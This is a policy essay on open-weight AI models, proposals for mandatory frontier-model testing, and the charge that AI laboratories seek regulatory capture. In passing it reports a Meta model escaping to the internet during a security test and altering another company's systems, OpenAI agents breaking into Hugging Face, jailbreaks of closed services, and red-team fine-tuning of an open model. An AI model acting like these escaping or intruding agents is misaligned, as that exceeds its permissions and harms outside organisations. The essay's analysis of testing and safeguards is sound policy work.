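One argument for open weights is that they give access to people who cannot train a large model themselves. The signatories write that startups, universities and public institutions can use them to build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026), Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, who each write a technology newsletter, trace open source back to the free software movement. It began at MIT in 1983, when even teaching with software or fixing a printer meant dealing with a large corporation. Students everywhere now learn to program on free tools. Lambert and Xu see open-weight models playing the same role in AI, and note that American startups in coding and law already build products on them.

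This argument holds only if a paid service is a poor substitute for open weights, which it clearly is for some research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that several kinds of scientific work, including safety research, depend on inspecting the weights directly, which a customer of a closed model can't do.

The best reply is that a rule for the most capable models would not affect most of this access. The letter itself recommends that organisations run small, specialised models nearly everywhere and reserve frontier capability "for genuine frontier problems". A university that followed this advice would seldom need a model covered by a testing rule. Lambert answers that businesses choose open-weight models because they expect them to keep improving. If the coverage threshold stays fixed while the field advances, a model that is exceptional this year will be ordinary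 in two years, and the exemption will protect less access each year. The effect on access therefore depends largely on whether the regulator moves the threshold, and in which direction.

The competition argument is about prices and power. Lambert and Xu describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly and open-weight models as its only counterweight. They complain that Anthropic reduced its most advanced model's capability for customers who were using it to improve other models. As precedents, they cite Linux, which broke Windows' hold on servers, and Android, which gave phone makers an alternative to Apple. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini, more modestly, that Chinese models "apply some price pressure" and that everyone who pays for AI would welcome that.

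For this to work, open-weight developers must keep producing models good enough to compete. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replied that open models only partly address the concentration of economic power, because training and running them still takes a great deal of computing power. His reply is much stronger for training than for running. Once a model is published, dozens of hosting companies can offer it and undercut each other, which customers of a closed laboratory cannot arrange. Volunteers could write much of Linux in their spare time, but nobody trains a frontier model that way. The competition therefore depends on a handful of well-funded companies that choose to give their models away and could stop, so open weights lower prices today but give less assurance that the market will still be competitive in five years.

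### Control and inspection

An organisation that runs its own copy of a model can keep its data in-house, adapt the model and move it to another supplier's machines. The letter's signatories present this as protection against being locked in to a single provider. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), from the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives more concrete reasons. It says the firm and others use open-weight models for privileged or classified material that cannot leave the building, for work that a court or regulator may later want to audit, and for authorised security testing, which vendors of closed models regularly refuse to support even under contract. The suspension of Fable 5 in June gave every customer of a closed model another reason. A company that had built its work around Fable lost it for 18 days over a quarrel between Anthropic and the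 government, though nobody could have switched off a copy on the company's own servers.

The argument assumes that the user should hold this control. That is easy to accept for a law firm with confidential papers. But a developer who publishes weights gives the same control to everyone, including people who want to attack a hospital, and the hospital has no say in the decision. The argument is therefore strongest for models that could do little harm if misused, and most testing proposals already exempt those models.

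Open-weight models give users control but can also make them dependent on a new developer. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns European governments that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically would replace reliance on American companies with reliance on Chinese ones. A developer can't withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded, but the copy's owner still depends on that developer for the next version.

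The fourth argument is that outside inspection makes models more secure. It draws on a well-known saying about software, which Lambert and Xu quote: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The letter's signatories argue that a broad community can find a model's vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, while closed models may fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. A few closed models would also be single points of failure for everyone who relied on them.

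In ordinary software, somebody reads the code, finds the mistake and writes a correction, and users install it. The first and last steps work differently for a language model. Its weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code, so outsiders learn about the model mainly by experiment. A correction protects only the people who install it, and if a model will help to write a computer virus, an attacker will keep the uncorrected copy. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) calls for truly open-source models for science, which suggests that even sympathetic researchers want more than the weights.

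Inspection is still valuable because outsiders with the weights can test claims that a closed developer's customers have to take on trust, and what they learn may help protect other models. The *California Report* also cites the 2024 edition of a transparency index, in which developers who published weights were more open on average about how they built their models. This is a correlation, though, and publishing weights does not by itself make a secretive company more open.

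The argument also concerns who gets to use AI for defence. Amodei disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders, while supporters of broad access point to Hugging Face, whose staff turned to an open model after the July break-in. Whether attackers or defenders gain more has to be measured. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, makes a narrower claim that is easier to accept. He says volunteers who maintain open-source software will miss security bugs they could otherwise find if no company has admitted them to its cyber programme. Testing rules would not cause that problem, but any rule that delayed capable open-weight models would prolong it.

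### Where the camp sees the danger

Lambert and Xu oppose a ban but acknowledge that models which may reach frontier capability are worth monitoring for their security implications. Lambert was more alarmed about the politics in July, when he predicted in *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026) that the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. He expected open-weight models to reach that level within six months. He also expected any government review to move far more slowly for open models, partly because closed models are easier to secure and partly because their developers lobby better.

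Nearly five months later, no such ban exists. As of November, American officials had taken no restrictive or punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times. Lambert's practical objection to a ban holds up better than his forecast. He argues that if China does not ban the same model, attackers can still get it easily, and only the Americans who obey the ban lose access. He concludes that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open-weight models. Amodei came close to this conclusion when he wrote that testing would have to include China.

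Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun regard concentrated power as the main danger. If they are right, restricting model release would add to that danger, and the safety benefits would have to be large to justify it. This is a serious argument against a ban, but a weaker one against a test that most models pass, since a model that comes out a month late still breaks the monopoly. The argument also requires comparing two bad outcomes that nobody knows how to measure. Unlike a pandemic, a concentration of power can sometimes be undone by voters, courts and rivals. But a group that alone controlled a vastly superior AI might be able to stop anyone from challenging it.

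Sanfilippo thinks AI could wipe out humanity, but he ranks open weights as the mildest of the risks. He points out that a closed model is a few terabytes of data, which one person with access and bad intentions could leak. The result would be the same as an open release, except that the leaked model might never have been tested. Open-weight models come out after testing, and after customers have had access to similar capabilities through closed services for some time. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

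His point about leaks is a good argument for guarding closed laboratories, but it does less to excuse open releases, because a closed model may never leak. His claim that developers test open-weight models first is also too generous to many developers. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices the paper proposes for such models, and most met none. The time lag he describes does offer protection, but it shrinks as open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

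The investor David Friedberg goes furthest, calling restrictions on open source a "path of tyranny" on the *All-In* podcast in November, in remarks that Freedom Bunker (2026) reposted. He said that people who control what others may see and use become tyrannical without intending to, because they believe they are right. He would have governments punish people for what they do with software rather than restrict the software itself.

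He was responding to a fairly mild idea. According to Reuters, the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. The rule would cover Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to discourage the models' use without forbidding it. The administration had not adopted the plan, and Reuters could not tell whether it was gaining support.

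Friedberg argued that even a label creates "a regulated monopoly for the closed source products". A notice on a website seems unlikely to do that, and his co-host Chamath Palihapitiya predicted that it would achieve nothing because companies would post it and keep using the cheaper model. The plan also singles out models by country, so an American developer of open-weight models might gain from it. Friedberg would instead punish misuse, which is how the law treats most tools. That works when the police can catch the offender and the damage is limited, but it offers little protection against someone who releases a virus and does not expect to be caught.

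### The terms on which some advocates accept testing

Sanfilippo is the clearest example of an open-source programmer who wants binding safety rules. Once models are dangerous enough, he writes, the laboratories need controls that only "strong common rules" can establish, and no company should judge on its own whether its model is safe. He would leave that judgment to a joint organisation of experts from around the world, recognised by the governments of the countries where frontier companies work. He would not accept an American agency with secret standards. He also asks regulators to consider the harm of delay, because slower medical progress means that some people die who could have lived.

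The American startup Reflection AI, an original signatory of the letter, has a different condition. According to press coverage quoted by Lambert, its representative argued at a June meeting about the government's testing programme that open-source models should have exemptions based on their capabilities. Taken at face value, this implies that some open-weight models would be capable enough to need a review. Reflection had not yet released a public model, so the exemption would have mattered to its own plans.

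Lambert has not endorsed compulsory testing. He calls how to handle open-weight models as capable as Claude Mythos "a hard question" and says the country needs to find the right policy, which he thinks is probably not a flat ban. Among the larger signatories, OpenAI has gone furthest towards a legal duty with its June plan.

Some people outside the movement have looked for common ground. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer may release a model more widely if it shows that the model is safe. Mishcon de Reya's writers think capability thresholds with an exemption for small developers are the right structure, but that AI laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. They add that a rich laboratory can more easily afford testing than a small open-source team can. Sanfilippo also does not want the companies to decide alone, but his concern is who judges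 each model, while the Mishcon writers are concerned with where the thresholds lie. A statute could address either concern, although Sanfilippo's international body would need a treaty or something like one.

### How a neutral test can disfavour open weights

The most specific objection to testing, which independent judges would not remove, is that the developer of an open model cannot promise the same safeguards as the developer of a closed one. A closed model's developer can promise to vet its customers, watch for misuse and patch a dangerous model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that no one can do these things centrally once the weights are public. If a regulator judges a model together with such safeguards, a closed version will pass more easily than an open version of the same model, even if the law never mentions weights.

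Anthropic's June framework (2026) shows how this could happen. Under one of its options, an agency could act if a developer's models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". Another clause would hold all equally capable models to the same standards and forbid an agency from favouring or disfavouring a developer on grounds unrelated to the model's capabilities or "evaluation record". But that record includes the safeguards, so the clause would not stop an agency from approving a closed model and rejecting an equally capable open one.

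Suppose two companies each train a model that would enable 100 attacks without safeguards, and the regulator tolerates ten. The closed developer's filters and account checks stop 90 attacks, so its model just passes. The open-weight developer also builds in filters, but attackers remove them and all 100 attacks succeed. To pass, its model would have to be a tenth as dangerous before safeguards. More generally, if safeguards stop a share *s* of attacks that use the closed model and none that use the open one, the closed developer can release a model 1/(1 − *s*) times as dangerous before safeguards under the same limit, and this gap widens as the closed model's safeguards improve.

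If the filters really stop 90 of 100 attacks, the regulator has measured a true difference in risk, and open-weight developers are asking it to ignore that difference. Their complaint is much stronger if the regulator credits safeguards that fail in practice. Lambert notes that outsiders gained unauthorised access to Mythos even when Anthropic had restricted it to a very small group, and that people keep finding jailbreaks for closed services. If a jailbreak cut the number of attacks stopped from 90 to 45, then 55 would succeed and the closed model should fail the test too. Thieves who copied the weights would avoid the filters altogether. A fair test would make closed developers prove that their safeguards survive determined attack, and would account for the chance of theft.

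The problem is worse if a law requires a particular safeguard instead of merely giving credit for it. Amodei's November principles would let an agency block a model that lacked the measures required at its level of capability. If those measures included monitoring users, no developer could lawfully publish the weights of such a model, however well it did on every other test. Europe already has rules that fit open weights badly. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to secure unreleased weights and monitor models on the market, but that neither commitment deals with the risks once the weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives another example, a duty to watermark a language model's output, which nobody can enforce when users can remove the watermark.

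In early August the Trump administration told leading companies that its voluntary testing framework would not cover open-weight models. Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026) defended the decision, arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles, so treating them identically would produce paperwork without equal protection. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that a ban would be a terrible idea, but thinks the industry's campaign against one "overshot its mark". He objects to the exemption by citing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy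 argues that it makes no sense for that decision to excuse the new version from the tests that the old one needed.

MacCarthy's example is persuasive, because a model can get out of control in its developer's laboratory whether or not the weights will later be public. He is less convincing when he says that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. A closed developer can refuse to offer fine-tuning and can watch for distillation, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model without permission. He also thinks a ban on a model that had failed its tests could work, because the government can enforce it against hosting platforms and cloud companies. The ban would keep the model away from most ordinary users, but probably not from a capable attacker with a copy and the hardware to run it.

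A better test would evaluate an open-weight model in the form an attacker would use. OpenAI did something similar before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and went ahead with the release after concluding that the fine-tuned version was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. OpenAI set its own standard and no outsider supervised the decision, but an independent tester could use the same method, which doesn't rely on any promise about monitoring. Models would also do better on such a test if their protections lasted after release. Sanfilippo mentions one such protection, which is to leave certain branches of science out of the training data so that the model never learns what an attacker would want.

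Even with such a test, an open-weight developer could not repair a mistake. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists some indirect ways to notice misuse, such as monitoring published modifications and abuse of comparable closed models, but finds that these do not close the gap in what developers can see. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for a larger margin of safety before weights become public. It would then be legal to offer some models as a paid service but not as a download. Open-source advocates who accept testing would have to accept that too, and the conditions that Sanfilippo and Reflection AI set out do not indicate whether they would.

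## The charge of regulatory capture

Open-source advocates say that a neutral test would burden them more than their closed rivals. The charge of regulatory capture is the further claim that the leading companies want such rules, or will shape them, for their own benefit. This charge was a common reply to Amodei's November essay. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that his proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and Hot Air passed on a joke that retitled his September essay "We Must Regulate My Competition".

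People who make the charge mean different things by it. Some expect rules so strict that only the largest companies can comply, while others expect rules so weak that those companies need not change anything.

### The theory behind the phrase

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit rather than to protect the public. The state has the power to coerce, which no company has, and an industry may use that power to get a subsidy, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices.

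Stigler thought cash was the least useful favor an industry could get from government, because the industry has to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracts. Oil import quotas cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, though half that sum in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. On his account, refiners preferred quotas because new refineries would have claimed a share of the cash. Airlines had even better protection, since the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk carrier start since its creation in 1938.

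Stigler's example of a substitute is closer to the dispute over open weights. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler compared weight limits across the states and found that they were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and also where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

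Safety could also explain the truck weight limits that Stigler attributed to the influence of farmers and railways. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that thinly populated states would have both longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a regulator who cared only about safety might have set the same limits. They add that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and that he assumed, without showing it, that whatever helped an industry hurt the public. The deregulation of airlines and trucking in the late 1970s and early 1980s is also hard to reconcile with his emphasis on entry barriers.

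Stigler did not think industries got everything they wanted. Politics gives small firms more influence than the market does, so the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Exempting startups from an AI bill reduces the harm to small companies, but it doesn't prove that large companies didn't influence the law, because Stigler's theory predicts some such concession.

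The theory also depends on voters having little reason to follow the details, which was true of oil quotas but may be less true of AI. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes one person who thought voters in the November midterms had shown they were "unhappy about AI". The Democrats who take over both chambers of Congress in January seem to have noticed.

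In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained why rules that serve private interests also attract sincere supporters. He writes that he began reviewing federal regulations in 1976 hoping to teach officials some economics, and found that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and so support laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for the same laws on moral grounds and give politicians a respectable reason to pass them.

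In the AI dispute, safety advocates would be the Baptists and the large laboratories the bootleggers. The comparison does not settle whether safety advocates are right about the risks of AI. It fits the laboratories imperfectly, because a bootlegger profits by breaking the law he supports, while Anthropic would have to obey a testing law. A foreign developer whose untested model Americans could still download would be closer to a bootlegger. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

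By the 2010s, "regulatory capture" had become a standard explanation for almost any failure of government. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people rarely test claims of capture and often use them to demand that a policy be abandoned when it could be reformed. They discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and future attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission would satisfy the popular demand for supervision while the supervision stayed "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted.

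Their own definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, covers regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To prove it, a critic has to do three things:

- say what the public interest requires, in terms that evidence could overturn
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
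- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change

### Two charges that predict different laws

The published proposals offer some evidence about which charge is more plausible, because a company would need an enforceable law to keep out competitors and an unenforceable one to be left alone.

| Feature of the law | If the aim is to shut out newcomers | If the aim is to leave the leaders alone | Amodei's November principles |
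|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Reaches new or smaller rivals | Matters little, because the duties are light | Frontier companies only |
| Power to block a model | Strong | None, or only in an emergency | An agency could block training, internal use or release |
| Standards | Costly for rivals to meet | Written by the companies themselves | Set by a qualified agency; no values yet |
| State laws | Matter little | Federal law overrides stricter ones | States could go further in most areas |
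| Liability | Audits take the place of lawsuits | Compliance protects a company from lawsuits | Companies stay liable even if they comply |

Amodei's principles are a poor fit for the fear of weak rules. They fit the fear of strict rules better, because an agency that can block a model can block a competitor's, but their narrow coverage makes that fear less plausible. OpenAI's June plan, under which CAISI could not stop a launch, is much closer to what people who fear weak rules would predict. The charge of capture becomes impossible to refute if both the power to block a model and the lack of that power count as evidence for it.

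One kind of law would prove both groups right. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, an opinion piece from May, warns that the government could make Anthropic's existing practices the federal standard. Anthropic would then change nothing, while its rivals paid to adopt its methods or left the market. Lawmakers can check for this by asking what a rule would make Anthropic do that it doesn't already do. Requiring embedded evaluators would change little, since the company has begun working with them. The speed limit would change more, because the proposed wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic is trying out.

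### The argument that the rules would shut out competitors

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, made this charge in September, days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. The columnist Erick Erickson quotes him in Townhall: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Sacks also denied that METR was independent of Anthropic, though that question is more about funding and staff than about the rules. He wrote that if the companies insisted on their own framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

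Erickson gives the fuller argument. At the end of the column he reveals that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of it at his request and concluded that the pattern looked like a campaign for capture. That is a good joke at Anthropic's expense, but Claude has no inside knowledge of the company's motives, so the column has to stand on its reasons. Together with similar pieces, it amounts to this argument:

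1. Testing and auditing have large fixed costs, which a big company can absorb more easily than a small one.
2. The rules would impose those costs on the competitors that threaten the leading companies.
3. Those competitors would fall behind or give up, leaving the leaders better off than they would be without the rules.
4. The public would lose more from weaker competition than it gained in safety, and liability for harm would protect it at less cost.
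5. The leading companies are asking for the rules because they expect this result.

The proposals would be an attempt at regulatory capture if all five premises were true, but not if only some were. If only the first three were true, the rules would be an entry barrier, and some entry barriers are worth having, such as the one that keeps untrained people from performing surgery. If the fourth were also true but not the fifth, the rules would be a good-faith mistake.

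The premise about fixed costs is the best supported. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) recalls that in 2018, when Facebook was offering to help Congress write rules for social media, Mark Zuckerberg admitted that a company as large as his had the resources to follow more rules and that a smaller one just starting might find it harder. Carpenter and Moss cite 1987 work by the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, who reported that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small firms.

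But the premise covers only part of what Amodei wants. An audit may cost a small developer as much as a large one, but a company made to wait loses whatever it would have gained by using its new model sooner, so a 60-day wait could cost a market leader far more than a company with few customers.

In the published proposals, the threshold determines which developers need approval, and those below it need none. Erickson mistakes it for a standard developers must meet to be approved, predicting that if Congress sets up an approval process based on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". *Dossier* raises concerns about seven engineers in Miami or Austin, but they would fall far below the revenue and spending limits in Anthropic's June framework. *Dossier*'s article appeared in May, before that framework came out. It attacked a *New York Times* article in which two former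 White House officials, Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, asked Congress for mandatory audits, and it noted that Buchanan was an outside adviser to Anthropic.

Congress could lower the threshold later, and the Civil Aeronautics Board is a warning about how an agency may use a power to refuse entry. But critics who rely on this possibility should acknowledge that they are predicting future amendments.

Erickson thinks Meta is the most exposed competitor because of its open-weight models. He also reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit the year before. Meta could therefore pay for any audits Congress required, so fixed costs can't explain why the rules would hurt it. Open-source advocates offer a better explanation when they object that a neutral test can favour closed models. Their objection deserves an answer even if Anthropic's motives are pure.

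Neither Erickson nor *Dossier* measures the cost of mandatory testing or compares it with the cost of training a frontier model. Erickson says that Meta's models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and that the gap will close on its own unless Washington keeps it open. A mandatory test could keep it open if open-weight models took longer to pass. A limit on the pace of development that applied only at the frontier would help close it, because companies just behind the frontier could keep going while the leaders waited.

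The cartel version of the charge avoids this difficulty. The members of a cartel agree to compete less, which hurts their customers even if they don't keep newcomers out. Leading laboratories that agreed to slow down could spend less on training and sell their existing models for longer. Amodei wrote in September that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions about pace. Erickson calls this statement the strongest evidence for Sacks's case, since without the government's involvement, talks between competitors about how fast each will move could break the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements in restraint of trade.

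The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes another passage from the same essay, in which Amodei wanted regulation to reach every American frontier company, including those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". This alone is not strong evidence of a cartel, because a safety agreement would also have to discipline members who break ranks if a single careless developer could cause the catastrophe. The two would differ in who sets the pace and what else the companies discuss. Private talks about prices or customers, for example, would look like a cartel. Amodei's November principles would leave the decision to a public agency, which offers some protection, though the agency would need much of its information from the companies.

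### Whether liability would work better

The fourth premise depends on what the proposed rules are compared with. Erickson compares them with product liability, which he says Amodei's September essay does not mention. In his view, an audit costs the same however much harm a product does, whereas liability grows with the harm, so liability would be expensive for Anthropic and cheap for a harmless startup.

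Amodei's November essay answers part of this criticism by removing the suspicion that audits are meant to replace lawsuits. According to Infocom, its safety rules would add to existing tort law, under which people sue for injuries, and a company that had followed every rule could still be liable. Erickson wrote two months before this essay, so it does not show that he misread Amodei's earlier one. It may even show that Amodei had listened to critics.

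Even if the September essay had not mentioned liability, developers would not have been exempt from it. Lawfare explains that tort law already applies to frontier developers by default, unless legislators change it. The same article notes that regulations and industry standards can strongly influence how courts decide liability, which is a reason to read any future bill closely. A developer could argue to a jury that passing every federal test shows it was careful. Amodei's principle, as reported, includes no guidance on how much weight a court should give this argument, which could matter a great deal to someone trying to sue.

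Erickson could also fairly object that leaving existing liability in place does not expand it. He may think Anthropic should pay for harm even when nobody can prove carelessness, which the November essay does not propose.

However, his claim that liability is easier on startups is doubtful. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which speaks for what it calls "Little Tech", argues in *a guide to crafting a liability regime* that founders would be less likely to build general-purpose tools if they faced crippling fines for what others do with them. A large company can also survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a small one. And liability works worst for the catastrophes that prompt calls for testing, because no company could pay for the damage. Liability is therefore a useful addition to testing, but a poor replacement for it where the worst risks are concerned.

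### Whether the companies intend it

The premise about intent is the hardest to establish, because benefit alone doesn't prove it. Carpenter and Moss give the example of federal limits on cotton dust in factories. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had paid to comply, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have survived because the public liked it, or because American institutions make any rule hard to change.

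Another popular argument concerns timing. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. The coincidence is real, but Anthropic's call for mandatory testing also followed its experience with Mythos Preview. According to *The American Conservative*, Amodei had asked the Senate for a "testing and auditing regime" in 2023. His interest in the idea predates the competition said to explain it, even if his company's lobbying has varied since.

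Amodei's motives are unusually hard to infer from his conduct. He writes in the November essay that Anthropic can pull other companies towards better practices more effectively when it leads the market, although leading also speeds up the whole field. Someone who believes this will want Anthropic to win for the sake of safety, and will often do exactly what a person who only wanted the money would do. His motives are easier to judge when safety and money favour different choices, as with a rule that would protect the public but take away Anthropic's lead.

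The argument that strict rules are a means of regulatory capture is therefore incomplete in the published texts. Its first premise is largely true. Its second is true of a few large competitors, but not of the startups that the argument's supporters usually mention. The remaining steps need evidence about costs and conduct that essays and columns cannot supply.

### The argument that the companies will write weak rules

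Critics on the left tend to want more regulation but worry about who drafts it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway argued in more detail in May against the working group that the White House was then considering. She said that reviewing a model means little if a bad result has no consequences, and that a group designed with the companies it would review could not be independent.

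Hatheway writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An agency that wants to test a frontier model therefore has to borrow expertise, equipment and access from the companies it is supposed to judge. By her account, officials may come to see the problem as the companies do, without any corruption, simply because they have nobody else to ask. She proposes a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computing power and stable funding, to test models and publish the results.

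She compares this with medicine, where drug companies must run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration. The companies pay for and run the trials themselves, and the system works because the agency decides what they must measure and whether the results are good enough. The comparison therefore supports a slightly different conclusion from hers, that AI companies could probably do much of their own testing too if someone else set the standard and could reject results that fell short.

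Research on AI policy has also found more concern about weak rules than about strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. They mentioned agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence, in 15 of the interviews. A company can set the agenda by, for example, persuading officials to spend more time on future catastrophes and less on privacy or discrimination.

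The study is useful evidence of what informed people feared and how they thought influence worked. It can't show that companies captured any particular policy, because interviews record opinions and these took place well before the proposals of 2026. It does suggest that excessive regulation, which some people mean by "regulatory capture", is the less common worry among specialists.

Amodei has a fair reply to the charge that he wants weak rules. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he considered existing transparency laws inadequate and wanted "more serious and binding regulation of AI". His November principles went further. But an essay commits him to very little, and the October industry draft that Anthropic's lobbyists promoted included a much narrower power to block models. If Congress passes something like that draft and Anthropic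 welcomes it, the critics of weak rules will have been right about the law, whatever Amodei preferred.

Olney's letter clearly describes the danger that a commission with a reassuring name and little power would calm the public and make a tougher law less likely. It doesn't prove that the railways succeeded. People who fear this kind of capture should ask for clearer standards and a regulator with its own experts, while people who fear an entry barrier will usually ask for less regulation. The two groups can therefore agree that "capture" is the problem and still want different policies.

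### Whether a company's interest discredits its warning

Defenders of the laboratories sometimes call the whole charge a fallacy, since a claim can be true no matter who benefits from it. They are right about the claim, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous whether its developer hopes to hurt competitors or to save lives. The investor Michael Burry has dismissed the companies' warnings as self-serving "hype and puffery". *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (Goble, 2026) reports this and replies that a real danger and a commercial advantage can exist together.

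But the reply goes too far if it means that interest is irrelevant. Outsiders often can't inspect an unreleased model and have to decide how far to believe the company that built it. How much a warning should change their minds depends on how likely the company would have been to issue it anyway:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the model is dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if it is safe)

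Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, which is odds of one to four. A tester with nothing to gain would flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so its warning multiplies the odds by nine and raises the probability to about 69%. A company that profits from alarm might flag the same share of dangerous models but 60% of safe ones. Its warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the probability to about 27%.

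The numbers are invented, but whatever numbers one picks, the company's warning deserves less weight than the tester's. It still isn't a reason to think the model safer than one did before the warning, as long as the company is at least a little more likely to warn about a dangerous model than a safe one. Burry's suspicion could justify ignoring the companies, but it can't show that there is nothing to worry about.

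Distrust of the AI companies is a reason to discount only the claims that people have to take on trust. Nobody has to trust Amodei to believe that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because Hugging Face was the victim and OpenAI admitted it, to its own embarrassment. The anonymous reports about unreleased models are harder to trust. Independent testing would help people check such reports, so those who distrust the companies' warnings have their own reason to want it.

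It is also unclear whether alarm about AI serves Anthropic's interest. It may advertise the power of the company's models and encourage rules that help it, but it may also frighten customers and investors. Erickson cites a report that Anthropic's share-offering documents would list public backlash against AI as a risk to the business. The six-week training delay is better evidence of sincerity than another essay would be, because it presumably cost money. Even so, a company worth about $1.5 trillion can afford the delay, and a reputation for caution has commercial value.

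When Nvidia and Meta executives say that open weights are safe enough, outsiders should be as skeptical as they would be of a warning from Anthropic. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Meta would lose from a test its models could not pass.

### What the Carpenter–Moss test can show before there is a law

Carpenter and Moss designed their capture test for existing regulation, and Congress has not enacted any of the proposals for mandatory testing. Applying the test to Amodei's November principles is still useful because it shows what a critic would have to find to support the charge.

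Defining the public interest is possible but contentious. One possible definition is that a good law lowers the chance of mass-casualty attacks and loss of control without keeping out competitors whose models are equally safe. Evidence could overturn that definition, for example by showing that the tests do not predict which models are dangerous. Delangue and LeCun would want it to give much more weight to the concentration of power, and they might see regulatory capture in a law that Senator Warner considers sensible.

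The next step, showing that policy moved, can't be completed yet because there is no new law to compare with an earlier one. A critic can point to clauses that would favour Anthropic if enacted, such as credit for safeguards that only a closed model can have, but these are only proposals in an essay. Anthropic's action is public, but its intent is disputed, and the action cannot have caused a policy change because none has happened.

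So the test can't show whether the November principles are a product of regulatory capture. It will be more useful once a bill starts moving through the legislature, when observers can track who asks for changes to the coverage threshold, the deadline for testers or the standard for blocking a model, and whether the text then changes to match.

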